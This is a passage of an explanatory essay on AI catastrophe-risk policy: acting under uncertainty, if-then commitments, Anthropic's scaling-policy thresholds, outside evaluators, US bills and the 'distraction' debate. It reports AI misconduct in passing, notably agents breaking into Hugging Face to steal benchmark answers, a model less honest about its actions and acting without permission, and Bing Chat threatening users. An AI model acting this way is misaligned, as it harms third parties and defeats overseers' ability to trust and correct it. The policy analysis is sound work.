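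The measure might also cause harm. If it causes 5 units of harm whether or not the danger is real, the total expected loss from acting now is 20, which is no better than doing nothing. The measure might also make the danger worse, for instance by moving research to less careful developers. Suppose instead that it has an 80% chance of halving the expected loss from the danger and a 20% chance of doubling it. The total expected loss from acting now would then be 21. No test of an AI system can remove this uncertainty, because it concerns how companies and governments will respond to the measure. Reducing it requires trials of the measure itself or experience with similar ones.

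Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor insist. The example only requires a judgement about whether the chance is above or below 1%, but even that is disputed. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was above 1% among AI experts and below 1% among superforecasters.

The starting estimate of danger also affects how useful a test is. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If the example starts with a 50% chance of danger, waiting is worse than acting once the chance of a late test is above 1%, because the test would probably only confirm that the measure is needed. People who agree about how good the tests are may therefore still disagree about waiting for them because they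 started with different estimates of the danger.

### What happens during a delay

A test can also come too late because the response to it is slow. Suppose lawmakers need 18 months after a test result to draft a rule, pass it and hire inspectors. In that period, the best models' time horizon would grow 32-fold at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about sixfold at the older doubling time of seven months. From the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026, it would rise to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of work, at the faster rate, and to about 160 hours, or roughly a month, at the slower one.

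By the same calculation, lawmakers who want a rule in force by the time AI can complete a month's work would have to start when the horizon is about 28 hours at the slower rate, or about 5 hours at the faster one. The best public models have almost reached 28 hours and passed 5 hours long ago. A system with a 5-hour horizon may look harmless, so lawmakers who wait for an alarming result will tend to start too late. If they prepared the rule in advance and cut the lag to six months, the horizon would grow about threefold during the lag at the faster rate, instead of 32-fold.

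The calculated 32-fold rise in time horizon shows only how out of date a test result can be by the time the rule based on it takes effect. Danger may not have risen by the same factor.

Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks AI is progressing so fast that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. This would allow time to run tests and respond to the results. It also has significant drawbacks, and someone who thinks danger is much less likely than he does could reasonably refuse.

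### Will any result make people act?

Even a timely test is useless if nobody acts on the result. In his 2017 essay describing the conference panel, Yudkowsky argued that nothing short of advanced AI itself would ever make people agree that it was time to act.

He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student responded only 10% of the time. People in a group each tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting.

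Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm mainly lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but people can always explain smoke away. He expected AI's warning signs to be like smoke, with nothing that works like an alarm. He did not expect experts to help either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky therefore thought that anyone who wants to prepare later should already have a schedule of what to do and when, and that people without one are putting it off.

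An incident in July 2026 provides a rough test of this argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark, and thezvi called it a fire alarm in the subtitle of *AI #178*. But people disagreed about what it meant. OpenAI treated it largely as a failure of infrastructure and safeguards, while thezvi saw severe misalignment. Christiano later said it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The Breakthrough Journal essay found little sign that the agents had acted of their own volition. This disagreement closely fits Yudkowsky's description of smoke.

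According to AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, the hacks got far less public attention than a single resignation did in September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic with a warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that his post was viewed over 172 million times. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* notes that Geoffrey Hinton left Google over similar fears in 2023, and Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, without causing anything like this reaction. The essay tentatively suggests that the July hack, or AI's recent success with a famous mathematics problem, may have prepared the public.

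Without offering any new measurement, Coxon's resignation let people see that many others were worried too, which Yudkowsky thought was the purpose of an alarm. In *AI #189*, thezvi calls the result a preference cascade, meaning that each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, soon backed him. But President Trump called the warnings "a hoax", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thought companies could regulate themselves. The Financial Times wanted action, while the National Review suspected that the leading companies were seeking government protection. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* argued that both sides were partly right, because a slowdown would benefit the leading companies financially, but their agents were also doing things that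 programmers could neither predict nor accept. China also rejected Amodei's call, according to a headline that Shapira collected in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

Yudkowsky was right about agreement, but some people acted without it. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's own tests had shown the new model was less honest about what it had done and more willing to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI could act on those results without convincing anyone else. The decision was also easier because OpenAI already had a strong model on sale and would have lost little if the tests had been wrong. Altman described it as a normal decision about a product that would not have been good for users.

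The fire-alarm comparison leaves out how disruptive the response is. Most fire alarms are false, but people obey them because leaving a building takes five minutes. If every alarm closed the office for a year, people would ask for evidence of a fire first. An alarm about AI is therefore more likely to work if governments and companies have already agreed on a first response that causes little disruption.

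Besides the fear of looking foolish, competition stops people from acting. Rodriguez notes that the public, the companies and many politicians say they want AI to slow down, yet it hasn't. A company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so no company wants to go first. That problem would remain even if everyone accepted the same test result.

False alarms can also make people less willing to listen next time. After METR's report in November 2026, several forecasters expected superintelligence sooner, and Kokotajlo's baseline became an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *AI #194*, thezvi warned readers not to treat such forecasts as assurances, and expected critics to declare the forecasters discredited if 2027 was quiet. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of upheaval that year and another gives 1%. A quiet year is only about 1.2 times as likely under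 the second forecast as under the first, so the first person should lose only a little credibility if it happens.

### When calls for evidence serve delay

Some people ask for more evidence without wanting to find it. Casper and colleagues describe a strategy that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research that cast doubt on a danger, then argued that the science was too unsettled to justify regulation.

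In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill. They remove the words that identify the subject, which makes the statements hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess which is which.

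The similarity shows that people can misuse the argument, but not that it is wrong about AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, whereas nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger proved real. A complete list of calls for more evidence would include fears that proved unfounded, but people tend to forget those who were right to wait. Commercial interests in AI also don't all favor the same policy, since the heads of leading companies themselves asked for a slowdown in September.

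Casper and colleagues make the stronger argument that regulators who wait for evidence to appear by itself will get the evidence that companies choose to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory, and many have worked for the companies that new rules would affect or taken money from them. Of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy, five had business ties that the article did not disclose.

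"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concludes that the first goal of regulation should be to produce evidence. It lists 15 objectives of this kind and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. People who want to test first have good reason to support such rules, because they do far less harm than a ban if the danger is imaginary and make it more likely that a test will catch a real danger in time.

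### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments should make reducing uncertainty a high priority, but they oppose using uncertainty to justify drastic restrictions. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, limiting advanced AI to a few trusted companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate economic power.

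The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* considers a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harm that people expect but have not seen, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. This follows the logic of inductive risk, but it also counts lost liberty among the harms of a false alarm.

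They also doubt that such measures would work. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control which models companies may release, and then perhaps what researchers may publish. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

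They propose resilience instead, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience against hacking involves using AI to find flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying experts to report flaws as well. Resilience against biological weapons involves screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Companies already have experience with this approach. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders now use them routinely.

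Resilience has an advantage in the worked decision because it helps even if the AI danger is not real. Suppose better computer security costs 5 but saves 4 by stopping ordinary criminals. A false alarm about AI then costs only 1. If the same security would also prevent half of the loss of 1,000, it is worth buying when the chance of danger is at least 0.2%.

The AI Futures Project doubts that security would prevent anything like half of the loss. Its reply to the 2025 essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, agrees that ordinary controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, but compares relying on them against a superintelligence to using a good password against a national intelligence service. Defenders would probably depend on AI too, and if their systems were misaligned, those systems might side with the attacker. If security would prevent only 2% of the loss, buying it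 would require a 5% chance of danger, compared with 0.2% if it would prevent half. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which danger resilience has to withstand, and less about its value in general.

The AI Futures Project's other main objection concerns what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risks, where the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war. The group replies that forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely, and that unknown facts could settle either question. It also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in early March 2020 described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from the growth in cases, while the other thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world rarely changes fast. The first school was right, and the group argues that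 people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety.

That principle is sound, but the example makes it look easier to apply than it is. In March 2020 doctors knew that the virus killed people but didn't know how far it would spread. With AI, forecasters can extrapolate abilities but don't know how much harm each increase in ability would bring. The group anticipates the complaint that it has picked a scare that came true and ignored others, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It answers that it asks only for ordinary judgement about risks and benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still conclude that restrictions would do more harm than good.

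The AI Futures Project also argues that a distant danger can be worth preparing for now. Even if transformative AI is decades away, people may regret starting late, as they do with climate change and antibiotic resistance. This argument is strongest when preparation takes a long time but few resources.

Resilience also depends on political will, which even good evidence often fails to produce. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report warning that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries a dollar or two per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief more than on preparation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor,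 Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) still described resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Despite their disagreements, the AI Futures Project considers Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps 75% allies, because both sides want transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. None of these measures requires settling the probability of extinction first.

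## How do developers and governments tie action to test results?

People can agree on how to respond to a danger before they agree on how likely it is. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule to take a specific protective measure if a test gives a specific result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Whoever writes such a commitment has to do five things.

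1. Name a dangerous ability.
2. Choose a test that would show a model getting close to it.
3. Set a threshold below the point of danger.
4. Repeat the test at fixed intervals.
5. Bind a protective measure to the result, with a delay if the measure isn't ready.

Karnofsky's example is a model that could guide a would-be attacker through making a chemical or biological weapon. The attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model's advice would give the attacker a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, say more than 10%, the developer may offer the model only in a form that reliably withholds that advice, even from determined users. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

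Both sides of the dispute can accept this. People who expect the ability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while people who expect it never expect to pay for little more than testing. The commitment also uses both sides' methods. A catastrophic scenario determines which ability to test, the test result triggers the measure, and the trend determines how far below the danger point the threshold should be. If the ability doubles every d months, the developer tests every i months, and the measure takes r months to put in place, then

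threshold = danger level ÷ 2^((i + r)/d)

Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs another six to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, and a year passes before the safeguards are ready. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the ability would grow tenfold in that year, so the threshold has to be set at a tenth of the dangerous level. At the older doubling time of seven months, about a third is low enough. About a third is also low enough at the faster rate if the developer builds the safeguards in advance.

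The formula assumes smooth growth on a measurable scale, and in practice developers have struggled to set the margin. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer for growth in scale. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of changes that by October 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late and could not predict the buffer with confidence. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. At the recent doubling time, an ability grows by almost 80% in those three extra months.

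### One threshold, from test to consequence

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, gives two ways to reach that threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One is for a model to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline rate. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

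Anthropic found it increasingly hard to show that it was below the threshold. In February it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required more subjective judgement than it would like. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that evidence in May and found that the survey's sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had since appeared. By August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to be informative.

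Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's own best estimate for October was about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Because that range extends to both sides of the twofold threshold, the estimate can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

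On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. In effect, the company used a forecast to settle a question that its tests could not. Zinner gives a good reason for allowing this: by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. But outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the company's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts it had seen.

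Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it reached the threshold. It had planned to keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It had also planned to strengthen security, check its models' alignment systematically, and test its own safeguards with internal attacks that would find more weaknesses than its programme for outside testers. The policy lists more demanding steps only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to the filing, the company is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

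### When a test can no longer rule out the danger

Anthropic had already run into this problem with biological weapons. Announcing version 3.0 of its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

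Anthropic acted as if the models had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which includes filters that block dangerous biological content. This is a sensible default when the safeguards are affordable, as these were, but it is much harder to follow when the next level is very expensive or beyond any company's reach. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

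Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic said it did so because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate was against regulation, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Kaplan as saying that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

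Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments. His 2024 account had suggested such escape clauses. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to coordinate in future. Both points seem right. A promise with an escape clause can still be useful, but a government shouldn't count on it in the situation it was written for, when rivals are close behind and stopping is expensive.

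Some smaller revisions also loosened the rules. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Other revisions were corrections, as when the company clarified in April 2026 that "doubling" meant doubling the pace of progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. It is hard to tell from a single revision whether a company is applying what it has learned or yielding to pressure.

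*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests checking for this kind of drift by asking what triggers people would have written in 2020. It argues that AI has since met or nearly met them, for example by behaving deceptively, and concludes that companies should pause. That doesn't quite follow, because people in 2020 might have chosen some triggers badly. But under this check, anyone who thinks an old trigger was wrong has to explain what they have learned since.

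### How much evidence public rules require

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which he commissioned, counts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts attack a system as evidence, as well as observed harms. It sums up its approach as "trust but verify" and recommends that lawmakers be able to change both the values of thresholds and what the thresholds measure.

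The report supported no particular bill, but California passed SB 53 later that year. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not anyone has shown that they are dangerous. But as training methods improve, developers may be able to train a strong model with fewer operations than a fixed threshold. The report recommended adaptable thresholds to account for this kind of change.

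The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

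In early December, Congress was considering three major proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let the government limit how fast their abilities grow.

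The July version of FRONTIER sets a high standard of evidence. Under it, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Measure | Status | What has to happen before it binds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | A developer trains a model above a set size |
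| White House Accord | Voluntary | A company signs |
| MONITOR | Bill | A company wants to release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER's power to suspend development (July version) | Bill | The government finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI | Draft | Congress passes it and, for most measures, 18 months go by |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Company policy | The company observes or expects a doubled pace |

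The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as with Anthropic's biology tests. Under an approval system like MONITOR's, the regulator can withhold permission until the developer provides better evidence, whereas a power like the one in July's FRONTIER bill lets the developer carry on until the government has better evidence. AI may have changed a great deal by the time most of SAFE AI's measures start.

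Governments can adopt rules with little evidence at first if the rules are mainly meant to produce more. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about process, such as a duty to assess and report risks, from rules about what a company may build. Most of their 15 objectives concern process. They want governments to set up expert institutes and register advanced models. Developers would assess risks, give independent assessors access, monitor models after release and report incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. They also want companies to keep documents that a court could examine, because a company that has written down a danger can't easily claim later that it didn't know about it.

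The California report recommends several of the same measures, including outside evaluations, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Its co-lead writer, Rishi Bommasani, was the first author of the call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticised. The two camps disagree about how much evidence should come before strict limits, but much less about whether companies should have to disclose more.

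### A waiting period

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

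Nobody would have to show that the model is dangerous, so the rule would apply even if tests were inconclusive. The wait would also give testers time they now often lack, enough for automated tests and many expert reviews but far too little for a laboratory trial in which beginners spend months on a project. At METR's recent rate, the best models' time horizon grows by nearly half in 60 days and by about three quarters in 90.

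Anthropic already follows a weaker rule of its own. For 14 days, it bars any new model that advances the state of the art from research on future models, except for safety work. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if not satisfied with its progress.

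David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly complained that established companies can afford large legal teams, and that Amodei had not explained who would oversee the regulators.

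The objection is stronger against audits and paperwork, whose fixed costs weigh more on small companies, than against the waiting period, which would mostly delay the companies with the strongest models. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But other evidence supports Sacks's suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, examined a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers in October. He judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. In his later essay, Amodei asks for more, so the test of his proposal will be which bills Anthropic supports.

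### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work there within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI has admitted more organisations than Anthropic, but Anthropic has given one of them unusually wide access.

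During its earlier 11-week visit to Anthropic, METR found that the company's public risk report had understated how fast progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody outside the company could have found this from the public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions of METR's findings, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

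That concern is reasonable, since a report that helps every developer move faster would add to the danger it describes. A government evaluator could read the details without publishing them, but neither company's arrangement guarantees this access.

### Where thresholds fail

Critics complain that many thresholds are vague. Officials could argue for months about whether a risk is "imminent", and Anthropic's research threshold compares actual progress with the progress the company would have made without AI's help, which nobody can observe. An exact threshold, such as 90% on a certain benchmark, is easy to check, but models may soon pass it without being dangerous, or training may raise their scores without giving them the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A workable rule probably needs a broad description of the danger, specific but replaceable tests, and someone other than the developer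 to decide doubtful cases.

At present the developer usually decides what action to take on test results. In September a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate's leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The Accord lets a company choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them.

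Self-testing can also fail when a company acts in good faith. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its safety filters had an eleven-month gap in coverage, which the company had not noticed at the time. Evaluators therefore need to test safeguards as well as models.

Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments don't cover dangers their writers didn't think of, and that they suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He expects some measures, such as protecting models from theft, to help against unforeseen dangers too. In the July 2026 incidents, models attacked real organisations during developers' tests. A list of dangerous abilities can easily miss incidents of this kind because they happen during testing, and a threshold for releasing a model doesn't protect against harm at that stage.

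The incident reporting proposed in the California report partly fills this gap, because people can report harms that nobody predicted, and regulators could then add tests for them. This works only if a danger causes milder harm before it causes a catastrophe.

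## Does debating catastrophe draw attention from present problems?

Lawmakers who spend a session on rules against AI catastrophe have less time for chatbots that harm children or software that unfairly rejects job applicants. The best-known statement of this complaint is a June 2023 Nature editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly replied to it with their argument about the consequences of each kind of mistake.

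The editorial's headline is about attention, but the passage that the AI Now Institute reprints gives two other objections to debating catastrophe. One is that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while other communities have no part in it. The editorial quotes the institute's director, Amba Kak, as saying that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

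Swoboda and colleagues describe later versions of the charge. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that talk of extinction helps companies look safety-minded and helps politicians hide their failure to deal with AI's present problems. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees such talk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Both could be right about the motives even if talk of extinction doesn't draw attention from present problems.

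Whether debating catastrophe draws attention from present problems depends on what kind of attention is meant. The debate might reduce public concern about present harms, the time journalists and politicians give them, or the money and research effort spent on them. In each case, a smaller share for present harms is not enough to show that the debate drew attention from them. Suppose a newspaper runs four stories a month about AI, all on present harms. After a dramatic warning it runs ten, half of them on extinction. The share for present harms has halved, but readers get five such stories instead of four. A critic would have to show that the number of stories on present harms fell, or that it would have risen more without the warning.

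### What headlines do to public concern

The best evidence about public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

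One group of participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential risks. Another group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm. In the second, they rated the likelihood of the harm within ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third, they rated all of these.

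The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

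Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two figures in the top row and the 0.18 below them were still clearly significant. The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe and, in one experiment, immediate harm too.

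The fall of 0.42 is the only result that fits the claim that debating catastrophe distracts from present problems, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction (P = 0.051). The third experiment repeated the measurement with more people and found a slight rise. The P value reported for that rise suggests a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large loss of concern is unlikely among Americans. The experiment had no British participants, so a fall in Britain remains possible.

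Five headlines are far less exposure than weeks of news coverage. A bigger limitation is that the researchers decided which harms to ask about. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while an editor has to choose which story to print and a committee chair has to choose which hearing to hold. The researchers also collected a ranking, which would force a choice, but their published test of whether catastrophe distracts from present problems relies on the separate ratings. The experiments therefore can't show how legislators set an agenda or how donors divide a budget. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

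When the study appeared, Arvind Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the individual opinions the study measured from the coalitions that lobby for policy, but thought the argument had failed for coalitions too, because campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's work while refusing to work together.

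### Press and politics after 2023

Events in 2023 provide a rough test of Narayanan's claim about policy. Between March and May, an open letter called for a pause in AI training, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and leading scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. If politicians had only a fixed amount of attention for AI, we would expect them to have neglected present harms in the following months.

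President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British government's summit in November better supports the charge of distraction, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said this was because other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

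These examples don't show what politicians would have done without the warnings. One analyst, who works in AI governance and is closer to the camp worried about extinction, tried to estimate from Google searches how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations, most of them linked to present harms. After allowing for general interest in AI, the effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14. Interest in copyright and "AI ethics" seems to have fallen slightly, while interest in Buolamwini's organisation and the linguist Emily Bender rose. The analyst concedes that other causes probably affected both kinds of search, so the estimates are weak evidence, but they do count against a large, general loss of interest in present harms.

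### The dispute of autumn 2026

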